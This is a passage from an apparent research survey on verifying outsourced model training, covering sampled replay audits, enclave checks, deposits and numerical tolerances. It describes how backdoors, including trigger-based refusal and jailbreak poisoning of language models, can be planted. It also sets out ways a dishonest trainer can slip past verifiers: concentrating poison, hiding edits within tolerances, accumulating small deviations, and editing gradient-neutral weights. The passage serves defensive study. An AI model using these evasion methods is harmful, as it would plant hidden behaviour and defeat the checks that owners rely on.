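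The number m counts poisoned units of whatever size the verifier samples. Suppose the bank's dishonest trainer again packs 60 poisoned steps into six ten-step intervals. A verifier that samples single steps, with v at 10% and d at 90%, catches the attack more than 99% of the time. If it samples whole intervals at the same rates, m is six and the chance falls to 43%. Long intervals save storage, but they let an attacker hide many poisoned steps in one unit.

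The formula is too optimistic if the errors are not independent. Suppose a check always detects nine out of ten types of attack and never detects the tenth. Its average detection rate is 90%, but repeating the tenth type 50 times doesn't make it any more likely to be detected. Averaged over the ten types, the verifier catches a 50-step attack about 90% of the time, not 99% as the formula predicts.

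Sampling helps honest trainers because fewer checks raise fewer false alarms. With one false rejection per thousand honest steps, the bank's 6,000-step run would pass a full audit only 0.25% of the time, but it would pass an audit of 10% of its steps 55% of the time.

### Evidence from sampled runs

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested sampling on three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Its verifier re-runs k randomly chosen segments. If the trainer fabricated a share s of the run, the chance of catching the trainer is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With ten segments, the verifier should catch a run that is 10% fabricated about 65% of the time, and one that is 30% fabricated about 97% of the time. The measured detection rates roughly matched the formula.

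They also tried a check that covers every step without re-running any. The trainer submits statistics about each gradient, such as its size and spread, and a program compares them with statistics from the verifier's own training run. This exposed strong tampering with the direction of the gradients. However, none of the statistical detectors they tried rated a fabricated run that copied genuine statistics as more suspicious than an honest one, and only re-running segments caught it.

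Sampling also makes it practical to combine a slow enclave with fast, untrusted GPUs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination for differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds noise to limit how much any single record can affect the model. The GPUs compute the gradients, while the enclave keeps the weights and the random numbers, adds the noise, and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work. On language models, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, whereas training entirely inside the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training.

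Ge and colleagues' design accepts that a trainer may forge a few gradients without being caught. They assume that the trainer wants a more accurate model than the privacy rules allow, and they tested three ways of forging gradients for that purpose. With fewer than 50 forged steps, the trainer gained little or no accuracy, and the model leaked no measurable extra information about who was in the training data. Ge and colleagues do not claim that every attack this short is harmless. A poisoner isn't trying to improve accuracy, so the result gives the bank little reassurance about a backdoor that needs only a few dozen steps.

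### Drawing the sample after the trainer commits

All these probabilities assume that the trainer cannot predict the sample, so the trainer has to commit to the whole stretch of training before anyone draws the sample.

The random numbers for the draw must also come from somewhere the trainer cannot influence. If they were derived only from the trainer's own commitment, the trainer could prepare many slightly different commitments, work out which steps each one would select, and publish a favourable one. A run with 50 bad steps escapes a 10% sample with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 194, so the trainer would need about 200 attempts on average. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by mixing the commitments with a public random value that appears only after the trainer has posted them, such as the fingerprint of a later block of entries on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

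If the verifier waits until the end of training to draw the segments it will check, the trainer must store every checkpoint until then. In the scheme from Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits to one epoch at a time. After each epoch, it learns which segments the verifier has drawn, keeps those and deletes the others, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed, a trainer who has seen the last one knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs. The verifier can avoid this by drawing a sample from every epoch.

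Checks during training can also reveal the verifier's habits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can observe when an enclave on its own machines starts working, so it may learn how often the owner checks and which parts of the run the owner prefers to check. The paper recommends checking only after training has finished where possible, and otherwise changing the sampling strategy often.

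### Sampling blocks of layers and steps

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for owners who pay a company to fine-tune its secret model. The owner never sees the weights, so an enclave on the company's side does the checking. Their enclave had 16 GB of memory, too little to re-run one full training step of the language models they tested. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers during a few consecutive steps. For example, one block might cover layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24.

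In each step, a network passes a batch forward through its layers and then passes gradients back. What happens inside a block depends only on what enters it: values from the layer below, gradients from the layer above, and the weights and optimiser state at the start. The company records everything that crosses the block's boundaries and sends the owner the hashes. To check a block, the enclave does the following:

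1. It loads the recorded boundary values and compares them with the hashes.
2. It runs the block's layers forward and compares the output with the recorded one.
3. It passes the recorded gradients back through the layers and updates the weights.
4. It compares the new weights and optimiser state with those recorded at the end of the block.

The hashes must match exactly, while the recomputed numbers only have to agree within a tolerance.

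The owner can use hashes from an untrusted company because neighbouring blocks share boundaries. The output of one block is the input of the next, and the weights at the end of one block are the starting weights of a later one. The chain begins with the owner's data and a fingerprint of the original model, which the company must publish before it signs the contract. If the company tampers anywhere, at least one block will not follow from its recorded inputs, but the owner will detect this only by checking that block.

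Jin and colleagues measured the resources needed to fine-tune two language models on 2,048 examples. Larger blocks need fewer hashes and less storage, but each takes longer to check.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Stored data | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
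| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

These figures are for plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, the extra training time for Llama with 4 × 8 blocks rose from 21% to 33%, and checking a block took 83 seconds instead of 48.

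The extra training time does not include the checks. Llama's 32 main layers and the job's 128 steps divide into 128 blocks of size 4 × 8. At 48 seconds per block, a single enclave would need about 1.7 hours to check them all, while training without AFTUNE takes 63 seconds. Several enclaves can share the work without occupying the GPUs, but most owners would have to check only a sample.

Jin and colleagues give an example in which the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the owner checks ten. The owner has about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad block. If the company tampers with only one block, the chance falls to 1%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating the tampering like this is an attacker's best strategy.

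An owner who suspects a particular attack can catch it more often by choosing which blocks to check than by sampling them uniformly. For example, if the company secretly replaces 10% of the 2,048 training examples, the replaced examples fill 13 batches of 16 examples each, which can be packed into two groups of eight steps. Checking a random 20% of all blocks then catches the attack only 36% of the time. Half as many checks catch it 98% of the time if they are all on blocks containing the first layers, because the outputs of those blocks won't follow from the claimed inputs if the company trained on something other than the owner's data.

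This advantage depends on keeping the preference secret. If a company guessed the preference, it could process the honest batch in the first layers and tamper with a later block. Direct edits to the weights are also hard to detect because they can be confined to a few blocks. If the company alters 10% of the weights within one step, the edit can fit inside a single four-layer block, so checking half of all blocks finds it 50% of the time. With two-layer blocks, the edit spans at least two blocks and the chance of detection rises to 75%, but smaller blocks make training slower.

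AFTUNE also records how the finished model produces its answers, so the owner can check that the company is running the model it trained. This recording increased the two language models' response times by 4% to 15%.

### Re-training only the last layers

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verifier's work on each step instead of the number of steps it checks. In its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the trainer takes one step and the verifier then repeats part of it. The aim is to catch a backdoor at the step where the trainer plants it, before anyone devotes more computation to a compromised model. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues later designed the defence with sparse checks.

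Call the weights of the early layers φ and those of the last layers ω. The trainer updates both:

(φₜ₊₁, ωₜ₊₁) = (φₜ, ωₜ) − η ∇L(φₜ, ωₜ; Bₜ)

The verifier starts from the same weights and uses the declared batch, but leaves φ frozen and updates only the last layers:

ω′ₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η ∇ω L(φₜ, ωₜ; Bₜ)

Here ∇ω is the part of the gradient that belongs to ω. The verifier accepts the step if

‖ω′ₜ₊₁ − ωₜ₊₁‖ < ε

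Freezing the early layers does not change the correct update to the last layers in a single step. The gradient for ω depends on the early weights from before the step, which the trainer and verifier both have. If the trainer is honest, both should therefore get the same last layers, apart from hardware noise.

About two thirds of the work in a training step is the backward pass, which carries the gradient back through the network. The verifier still needs the forward pass, but it can stop the backward pass after the last few layers, which leaves roughly a third of the work. In the experiments, verification was up to three times faster than training.

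The verifier sets ε from the distances between its own honest runs, and this choice fixes the false rejection rate. For example, if 99% of those distances are below ε, the rate is 1% per check.

### Poison that the cheapest check missed

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. One attack made a model refuse legitimate requests that contained a trigger. The other, a jailbreak, was meant to make it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in the batch. The table shows how often each model refused legitimate requests with and without the trigger.

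| Poisoned share of the batch | Llama-3.2-1B | Falcon3-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% / 0.1% | 2.5% / 2.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.5% / 0.4% |
| 10% | 56.4% / 7.7% | 42.7% / 11.3% | 15.7% / 5.6% | 24.5% / 8.7% |
| 25% | 88.1% / 32.0% | 69.8% / 14.5% | 69.3% / 22.3% | 84.1% / 46.4% |
| 50% | 81.5% / 59.3% | 72.9% / 10.9% | 81.9% / 61.7% | 88.6% / 65.5% |
| 75% | 88.6% / 80.0% | 75.0% / 15.4% | 85.4% / 79.8% | 87.1% / 82.2% |

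More poison can make a backdoored model easier to spot. At 75% poison, three of the models refused about 80% of ordinary requests, which any test would reveal. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to use less poison, which is also harder for the verifier to detect.

The jailbreak needed more poison. With 10% poison, it succeeded on 18.4% of triggered requests for Llama and on less than 5% for the other models. With 75%, it succeeded on 58.9% for Llama, but Llama also complied with 56.5% of harmful requests that had no trigger, so the poison had mostly weakened the model's safeguards in general.

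The check that needs the least computation compares only the language modelling head, the final layer that turns the network's internal values into a score for each possible next token. For three of the models, this layer moved markedly further from the verifier's version once the trainer poisoned about 10% of the batch, but for Llama a clear shift appeared only at 50%. A trainer could therefore poison 10% of Llama's batch and get a refusal backdoor that worked on an average of 56% of triggered requests, without leaving a clear sign in the only layer the verifier compared. The success rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, but even a much weaker backdoor would matter to an owner.

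Comparing one, three or five more layers improved detection, including for Llama. For Falcon, the extra layers that made a significant difference held only 3.7% of the weights. Seddik and colleagues report how much the distances grew, but not how often a fixed threshold would reject poisoned and honest steps, so their results do not give a detection rate d for the sampling formula.

The verifier doesn't check layers outside the comparison in that step, which matters most if the trainer edits weights directly. A trainer could compute the last layers honestly from the declared batch and change an early layer by hand. The verifier would find the last layers correct, accept the step, and start the next one from the edited weights, so the edit would never show up as a discrepancy. Against this attack, d is zero even if the verifier checks every step. AFTUNE can check any layer because the company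 records the values and gradients at the block's boundaries.

A verifier could instead replay a random third of the steps in full, which takes about as much computation as comparing the last layers at every step. For a single poisoned batch, the last-layer check is better if it detects more than a third of such batches. Against ten tampered steps, exact replay has a 98% chance of detecting at least one, and it covers every layer.

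The protocol was better at detecting hidden steps. In tests on the smaller Qwen model, the trainer reported one step but secretly took up to three more on poisoned batches. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step, so the deception was easy to detect. But a verifier loses accuracy if it checks several declared steps together. The trainer's early layers keep changing while the verifier's stay frozen, so their results increasingly differ even when the trainer is honest.

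Seddik and colleagues list three main limitations. The trainer and the verifier must use identical hardware. The method is poorly suited to LoRA, which does not normally train the final layers that the verifier compares. The researchers tested only fine-tuning of small models, leaving larger models, initial training and reinforcement learning for later work.

### Deposits as a substitute for more audits

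An owner who cannot afford more checks can require the trainer to pay a deposit before starting, which the trainer loses if an audit finds a bad step. Even a low chance of detection may then make cheating unprofitable.

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, replays a random sample of training intervals and compares gradients instead of weights. The owner sets aside a reward R, and a committee of verifiers votes on each sampled interval. The trainer receives R and gets its deposit back if every sampled interval passes, but receives nothing and forfeits a sum S if any of them fails.

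Let D be the chance that the audit rejects a dishonest run, and A the chance that it rejects an honest one. An honest trainer spends C on computing, so its expected profit is

(1 − A)R − C − AS

A dishonest trainer spends C′ and gains an extra private benefit V if the owner accepts the model. Its expected profit is

(1 − D)(R + V) − C′ − DS

Honest work pays better when

(D − A)(R + S) > (C − C′) + (1 − D)V

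The left side is a cheating trainer's extra risk of being punished, multiplied by what it stands to lose. The right side is what it saves on computing plus its expected private gain. If D is no larger than A, no deposit can make honesty pay better, because the audit punishes honest trainers at least as often as dishonest ones.

Ignoring the reward and the savings on computing, the deposit S must exceed V × (1 − D)/(D − A), where V is the attacker's private gain. If the audit catches 5% of dishonest runs and wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest ones, the fraction is 0.95/0.045, so the deposit must be about 21 times the gain. If a backdoor in the bank's cheque reader were worth $10,000 to the trainer, the deposit would have to be about $211,000. An honest trainer would have a 0.5% chance of losing that money, an expected loss of about $1,060 per job, and would presumably ask for a higher fee.

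The result depends heavily on how many intervals were tampered with. The next table assumes that the verifier samples 5% of the intervals, always recognises a tampered interval in its sample, and wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest runs.

| Tampered intervals | Chance of detection (D) | Deposit as a multiple of the private gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21 |
| 2 | 10% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.08 |

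OVIG's recommended settings favour an attacker who can fit the poison into a single interval. Su and colleagues suggest intervals of 2,000 steps for a run of a million steps, which gives 500 intervals. A trainer could put up to 2,000 poisoned steps into one of them, and an audit of 25 intervals would have only a 5% chance of including it.

Su and colleagues priced this fine-tuning job at the rental rate of one consumer graphics card. They calculate a required deposit of about $493 when the audit covers 5% of the intervals and $2,436 when it covers 1%. These deposits may deter a trainer who wants to save on computing, since the savings cannot exceed the cost of the job, but a backdoor could be worth far more. By the estimate above, ignoring the reward, a $493 deposit deters cheating only if the private gain is less than about $23.

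Deposits also deter only people who would lose the money. Su and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants to maximise their profit and that most of the committee is honest. Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee who secretly adds a backdoor to the training data and then removes the evidence. The employee's company would lose the deposit, which gives it a reason to supervise its staff but may not deter the employee.

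A company's reputation can act as a further deposit, because the company could lose many customers if one attack is discovered. If it tampers with one step in each of 50 customers' runs, and each customer has a 9% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 99%, compared with 9% if it attacks only the bank.

### Why skipping work is easier to deter than poisoning

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that very few checks can be enough if the trainer's only motive for cheating is to save on computing. They want to replace the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve with useful training jobs. The trainer publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training, and the verifier then secretly picks some stages to repeat. The owner's instructions fix the random seed, so repeating an honestly trained stage should give the same weights.

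Suppose the job has 1,000 stages, the reward is twice the cost of training, no other trainer is competing for the reward, and the verifier is reliable. By their theorems, checking 16 stages makes honesty the most profitable choice even without a deposit. If a caught trainer also forfeits a deposit equal to the reward, checking one stage is enough. The number of checks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of stages when there is no deposit, and stays constant with this deposit.

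This small number of checks is enough because a trainer who cheats less also saves less. Skipping one stage in 1,000 saves 0.1% of the computation but puts the whole reward at risk. Skipping half the stages saves much more, but a handful of checks will almost certainly expose it. This reasoning doesn't hold for a backdoor, because its value to the attacker doesn't depend on how much computation the attacker skipped. Zhao and colleagues accept that a trainer with an outside interest in an incorrect model requires further defences, such as programs that look for abnormal training data.

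Deterrence creates a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. If penalties stop all cheating, a paid verifier never finds anything wrong and can save money by approving every run without checking it, which makes cheating safe again. The audit rate v in the formula therefore has to be the rate at which verifiers actually check, which may be lower than the rate they promise.

Zhao and colleagues address this by having the trainer plant "flags" for verifiers to find. A flag is a stage run with one of two alternative random seeds, and it is still valid training. The trainer flags some of the stages (20% in the experiments) and commits in advance to which ones. A verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies and pays a penalty for naming the wrong seed, so guessing loses money on average. Several verifiers check the same stages, and the protocol compares their answers.

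However, a dishonest trainer can claim that a bad stage is a flag, which by Zhao and colleagues' calculation halves the chance that a check exposes the stage. In their experiments, five verifiers checked the same 50 of 1,000 stages, each taking 6.1% of the training time. This caught almost every trainer who skipped a substantial part of the work. But if a trainer poisoned a single stage and computed the other 999 honestly, the verifiers would have a 5% chance of picking that stage and a 50% chance of then rejecting it, which gives a 2.5% chance of catching the trainer.

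## How the tolerance for numerical error lets attacks through

A replay check needs a tolerance for numerical error unless the trainer and verifier use one of the exact methods. A dishonest trainer can hide tampering within that tolerance, even in a step that the verifier replays in full.

### Choosing the tolerance

Numerical differences between an honest trainer's results and the verifier's vary from step to step. Ge and colleagues, whose enclave recomputes a sample of the GPU's gradients, found that the differences are tiny on the great majority of steps but can be ten times larger on a few. The large differences typically occur when an example's gradient is almost exactly at the size limit that private training imposes, because clipping can then magnify a rounding error. A tolerance just above the usual differences makes the verifier reject honest trainers on the rare steps, but raising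 it above the rare differences gives a dishonest trainer the larger allowance on every step.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the verifier measures a single number, honest errors follow a bell curve, and tampering shifts the number by a fixed amount. The table gives the chance that the verifier rejects the step, with shifts and tolerances in standard deviations of the honest error.

| Shift caused by tampering | Rejected with a tolerance of 3 | Rejected with a tolerance of 4 |
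|---|---|---|
| None (honest step) | 0.27% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% |
| 4 | 84% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% |

Widening the tolerance from 3 to 4 standard deviations makes false rejections about 43 times rarer, but the chance of catching a shift of 3 standard deviations falls from 50% to 16%. Real replay errors can include more extreme values than a bell curve would, which gives designers a reason to widen the tolerance further.

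A designer could instead calculate the largest difference that rounding can cause. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares calculated and measured tolerances in a system that checks a model's answers and settles disputes at the level of a single operation. With a calculated tolerance, the verifier never rejects an honest machine that follows the standard rules of computer arithmetic. But the tolerance has to be wide enough for the case where every rounding error pushes the result in the same direction. In a sum of 10,000 terms, that means allowing for 10,000 rounding errors, although random errors mostly cancel and typically leave the equivalent of about 100.

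For the type of network used in language models, the calculated tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times looser than those measured on four types of GPU. Attacks designed to stay within the calculated tolerances succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. With measured tolerances, no attack succeeded and the verifier rejected no honest results, even after Yao and colleagues tripled the tolerances. However, measured tolerances have no mathematical guarantee and may not suit other hardware.

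### Rare false rejections add up

Su and colleagues also use measured tolerances in OVIG, their scheme of random audits backed by deposits. For each of seven combinations of model and settings, they measured the tolerances over the first 100 steps of training and then checked the next 3,000 honest steps. The highest false rejection rate they report is 0.433%, or 13 steps in 3,000.

That rate is too high for an audit that checks many intervals and rejects the run after one failure. At an audit rate of 10%, with intervals of 2,000 steps, OVIG checks 50 intervals of a million-step run. If each honest interval fails with probability 0.433% and the errors are independent, the audit rejects an honest run with probability

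1 − (1 − 0.00433)⁵⁰ ≈ 19.5%

About one honest trainer in five would lose the payment and part of the deposit. Fewer trainers would lose money if the errors cluster in a few runs. The calculation also applies a rate measured on single steps to much longer intervals, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

Su and colleagues calculate deposits by assuming that an audit wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest runs. With 50 checks, that allows a false rejection rate of only about one in 10,000 per interval, so they multiply the measured tolerances by a safety factor of 3.

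The wider tolerances were tested by measuring them under one set of conditions and applying them under another, with 1,000 honest single-step intervals per test. Changing the verifier's GPU caused no false rejections, and changing the fine-tuned layers or the maximum text length caused at most one. But tolerances measured on a collection of maths problems caused 11 false rejections, or 1.1%, when the model was trained on general instructions instead. At that rate, an audit of 50 intervals would reject 42% of honest runs, so an owner who changes the data should measure the tolerances again.

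Even tests with no false rejections are weak evidence that the false rejection rate is as low as one in 10,000. After 1,000 independent checks with no rejection, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an audit of 50 intervals would reject 14% of honest runs.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A safety factor of 3 is harmless only if dangerous tampering produces differences much larger than the tolerance. Su and colleagues try to widen that gap by comparing gradients, where proof-of-learning compares weights. To check an interval, the verifier does the following:

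1. It replays the interval from the recorded starting checkpoint and obtains its own version of the final weights.
2. It computes the gradient on one batch twice, at its own final weights and at the trainer's.
3. It takes the difference between the two gradients at every entry and sorts these differences by size.
4. It reads off the sorted list at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and compares each value with its own tolerance.
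5. It repeats the comparison with each difference expressed as a fraction of the entry's size, and accepts the interval only if all 46 values are within tolerance.

Su and colleagues prefer gradients partly because the training step can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001, an error of 0.5 in a gradient entry moves the weight by only 0.0005. The gradient also reflects how much a change of weights matters to the loss. For a small change Δ,

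∇L(θ + Δ) − ∇L(θ) ≈ HΔ

where the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A change in a sharply curved direction produces a large difference between the gradients, while an equally large change in a flat direction produces almost none.

The percentiles help because a large change to a few entries can leave the total distance small. Suppose honest replay changes each of a million gradient entries by 0.001, for a total distance of 1. An attacker who changes 100 entries by 0.05 and leaves the rest exact produces a distance of only 0.5, which would pass a distance check. But the 100th percentile, the largest single difference, is 50 times the honest value and would fail even with the safety factor.

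To save time, the verifier can examine a random sample of the entries. For a layer with 24.9 million entries, sampling 200,000 cut the time to compute the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds per step. The sample reproduces the overall pattern of differences well, but it is less reliable at catching deviations concentrated in very few entries. If only 100 entries are wrong, the sample has about a 55% chance of including at least one of them.

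### Measuring the tolerances and paying for the audit

The owner or a calibration service sets the tolerances by training honestly for a short time and replaying the intervals on several kinds of GPU. Su and colleagues used ten, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For each gradient entry, they kept the largest difference that any GPU produced, then calculated the percentiles and applied the safety factor. The estimates were stable, differing from the reference values by at most 7.3% when based on 100 to 400 steps.

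Numerical differences between honest runs are usually largest early in training. Tolerances set from those early differences are less likely to reject honest work later, but they also leave an attacker more room near the end of the run, when honest differences are smaller.

The next table gives the total computation for a million-step fine-tuning job with verification, as a multiple of the computation without it. A committee of five verifiers checks the sampled intervals. The figures exclude the initial calibration.

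| Audit rate | Intervals of 1 step | Intervals of 100 steps | Intervals of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2× | 1.10× | 1.03× |
| 5% | 16.5× | 1.29× | 1.14× |
| 10% | 26.8× | 1.53× | 1.28× |
| 15% | 37.1× | 1.76× | 1.42× |

Short intervals create more work for the verifiers, who must load and authenticate many more checkpoints. Lengthening the interval from one step to 2,000 also reduced the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. An owner therefore has strong reasons to choose long intervals, even though they can require a wider tolerance.

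### How much manipulation each check accepts

Su and colleagues first tested four simple kinds of tampering: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and slightly altering the inputs. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals. At interval lengths of up to 4,000 steps, OVIG rejected all 200 and none of the honest ones. With one-step intervals, the differences were typically at least 700 times the tolerance, so d was effectively 1 for these attacks.

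An attacker who knows the tolerance can choose a manipulation weak enough to pass. In a second test, the trainer pushed each update towards a wrong answer as strongly as the verifier would accept. Su and colleagues measured how many of 100 chosen inputs switched to the wrong answer. They call this share the attack success rate, although the inputs contain no trigger. They chose inputs that the model answered correctly by the narrowest margins, so these were especially easy to flip.

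The results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, varied greatly between checks. A strength of 1 means the full push.

| Check | Strongest push accepted (order of magnitude) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 86% |
| Memorisation test | 1 | 86% |
| Behavioural test | 0.1 | 64% |
| Distance between weights, every step | 0.0001 | 0% |
| OVIG, every step | 0.000001 | 0% |

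Choi and colleagues' memorisation test gave no protection here. The trainer still used the declared data, so the model showed signs of recent training on it. The behavioural test compares the model's responses with those of six honestly trained copies. Su and colleagues reproduced only the central measurement of each rival method. Choi and colleagues' full protocol also replays suspicious segments, so the 86% figure applies only to the memorisation test.

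When nobody checked the training, the attack succeeded on all the chosen inputs for two other models, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the text classifier BERT-large. OVIG reduced the success rate to 0% for both.

OVIG accepted these manipulations because the attacker adjusted each push so that it would pass. The attack success rate was still 0% because the accepted pushes were too weak to flip any answers. On Qwen3-4B, they raised the wrong answer's score by an average of 0.0000034, compared with 0.618 when nobody checked. The median input moved 0.0014% of the way towards flipping.

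The test lasted 100 steps, and a longer attack might achieve more. If the pushes kept adding up at the same rate for a million steps, the median input would move about 14% of the way, and some inputs with very narrow margins might flip. This extrapolation is rough because later training could strengthen or undo the effect.

### Why long intervals weaken a distance check

The distance check worked well on Qwen3-4B only when the verifier compared the weights at least every few steps. The next table shows the attack success rate as the intervals between comparisons grew longer.

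| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Su and colleagues set the tolerance at the largest distance they had seen between honest replays. That distance grew with the interval, so the check accepted larger deviations by the attacker at longer intervals. For Qwen3-4B, 2,000-step intervals let the attacker change the model's output on every chosen input. ResNet-152 was already vulnerable with one-step intervals, so short intervals alone do not make a distance check safe. OVIG kept the attack success rate at 0% for all three models at every interval length in the table.

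Ordinary tests did not reveal the manipulation. In another experiment, an attacker targeted ten inputs and interfered with 100 of the 10,000 training steps for each input. All ten attacks succeeded on both ResNet-152 and Qwen3-4B. ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, while Qwen's rose by 0.02 percentage points.

### Tampering that leaves the gradient unchanged

OVIG covers only tampering that visibly changes the gradients. A backdoor in the bank's cheque reader could escape it. The bottom right pixel is dark in every ordinary image. If dark pixels enter the network as zeros, the weights attached to that pixel have no effect on ordinary images. A trainer could change those weights by hand so that a bright pixel pushes the network towards a 7. The edit would not change the loss or its gradient on a batch of ordinary images.

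The verifier would replay the interval correctly, find no difference between the gradients, and accept the edited weights. Plain gradient descent on ordinary images would not remove the edit, because the gradient for those weights is zero. A direct comparison of the weights could expose the edit if it were large enough, and exact replay would expose an edit of any size. Su and colleagues did not test this attack and do not claim to detect tampering that leaves the gradients unchanged.

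They also exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimiser state, which could affect later updates. Their guarantee assumes that somebody measured the tolerances honestly. The 0% results hold for the attacks they tried, none of which was a conventional backdoor with a trigger.

### How number formats change the room for attack

The tolerance also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while 32-bit float32 keeps about seven. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this tolerance in AFTUNE, their system for checking blocks of layers and steps. AFTUNE divides the distance between recorded and recomputed values by the size of the recorded values, and rejects the block if the result is too large.

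Jin and colleagues first studied a finished model answering questions. They searched for the smallest changes to its activations, the values passed from one layer to the next, that would change the answer. With bfloat16, many of these changes were about as small as the honest replay errors, so any tolerance that rejected the attacks would also reject many honest answers. With float32, honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below even the smallest successful change. The researchers therefore recommend at least float32 for checking answers. They add that an attacker would have trouble calculating such a change while a customer waits for a reply, but they do not treat this as a guarantee.

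Tampering with the weights during training was easier to distinguish from honest error. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or flip a chosen answer. Even with bfloat16, the changes they found were orders of magnitude larger than the replay error. They also tried two published methods for editing a backdoor into a language model, and both edits were clearly distinguishable from clean values when the verifier checked the affected blocks.

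Jin and colleagues treat the smallest change they found as a lower limit on what an attack needs, because that change had to work on only one input and a practical attack must work on many. But their search shows only that a change of that size is enough for one input, and a better search might find a smaller one.

The comparison also assumes that the attacker makes the whole change within one block of eight steps. However, each block starts from the weights the trainer recorded, including any small deviation the verifier has already accepted, so the trainer can add another deviation in the next block. Jin and colleagues' 128-step job has only 16 blocks, which leaves little opportunity for this, but a job of 8,000 steps has 1,000. If a backdoor needed a change 1,000 times as large as the tolerance, the trainer could in principle add one thousandth of it in each block, provided that honest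 training did not undo the earlier changes.

### Keeping an account of tolerated error

A verifier can limit this accumulation by adding up the differences it accepts. Ge and colleagues do so in their system for private training. They measure each difference in units of the size limit on a gradient, so a difference of 0.01 is 1% of the largest gradient a step may submit. For RoBERTa, a language model used to classify text, the enclave handles a checked step as follows:

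- **Up to 0.0016:** the enclave accepts the gradient and adds the difference to a running total. It stops the run if the total exceeds 0.088.
- **Above 0.0016:** the enclave recomputes the gradient in 64-bit arithmetic. If the trainer's gradient is within 0.01185 of the new result, the enclave accepts it and adds one to a counter. It stops the run if the counter exceeds 25.
- **More than 0.01185 from the 64-bit result:** the enclave rejects the gradient and stops the run.

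The 64-bit calculation helps honest trainers on the rare steps where 32-bit rounding errors become large. The counter is necessary because an attacker can deliberately create such a step and use the wider tolerance to avoid detection.

Suppose an attacker keeps every difference just below 0.0016. The total reaches its limit after about 55 checked steps. If the enclave checks 10% of steps, that takes roughly 550 training steps, over which the attacker accumulates about 0.9 units of deviation.

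The enclave checks only some steps, but it selects them secretly after the trainer has committed to each gradient. This lets Ge and colleagues calculate a limit for the whole run. For RoBERTa at an audit rate of 10%, they prove that a run has at most a 5% chance of passing with more than 5.48 units of tolerated deviation. The corresponding limits are 9.50 units for GPT-2 and 2.51 for an image classifier. Without the account, a tolerance of 0.01185 on every step would allow up to 168 units over a 14,210-step RoBERTa run.

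In their tests, a small tolerated deviation steered the model roughly in proportion to its size, so 100 deviations of 0.01 had about the effect of one full-strength forged gradient. On that basis, they estimate that with a 10% audit rate and no tolerance, the enclave would have a 98.5% chance of catching an attacker who needs the equivalent of 40 forged steps. If the attacker can hide ten steps' worth of forgery within the tolerance, the chance falls to 95.8%.

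Ge and colleagues built the account to support claims about differential privacy. It limits the total size of the accepted deviations, but their proof does not cover how those deviations affect the model's behaviour. They did not test whether 5.48 units would be enough to plant a backdoor. Ordinary training need not limit the size of gradients, so an owner using it would also have to choose another scale.

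The limits also need regular adjustment. Numerical differences in honest training use up part of the total error allowed, so a longer run needs a larger total, and the differences must be measured again when the GPU type changes. Ge and colleagues confirmed on one fresh RoBERTa run that the chance of stopping an honest run was very low, but they did no such test for GPT-2 or the image classifier.

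### A detection rate for each attack

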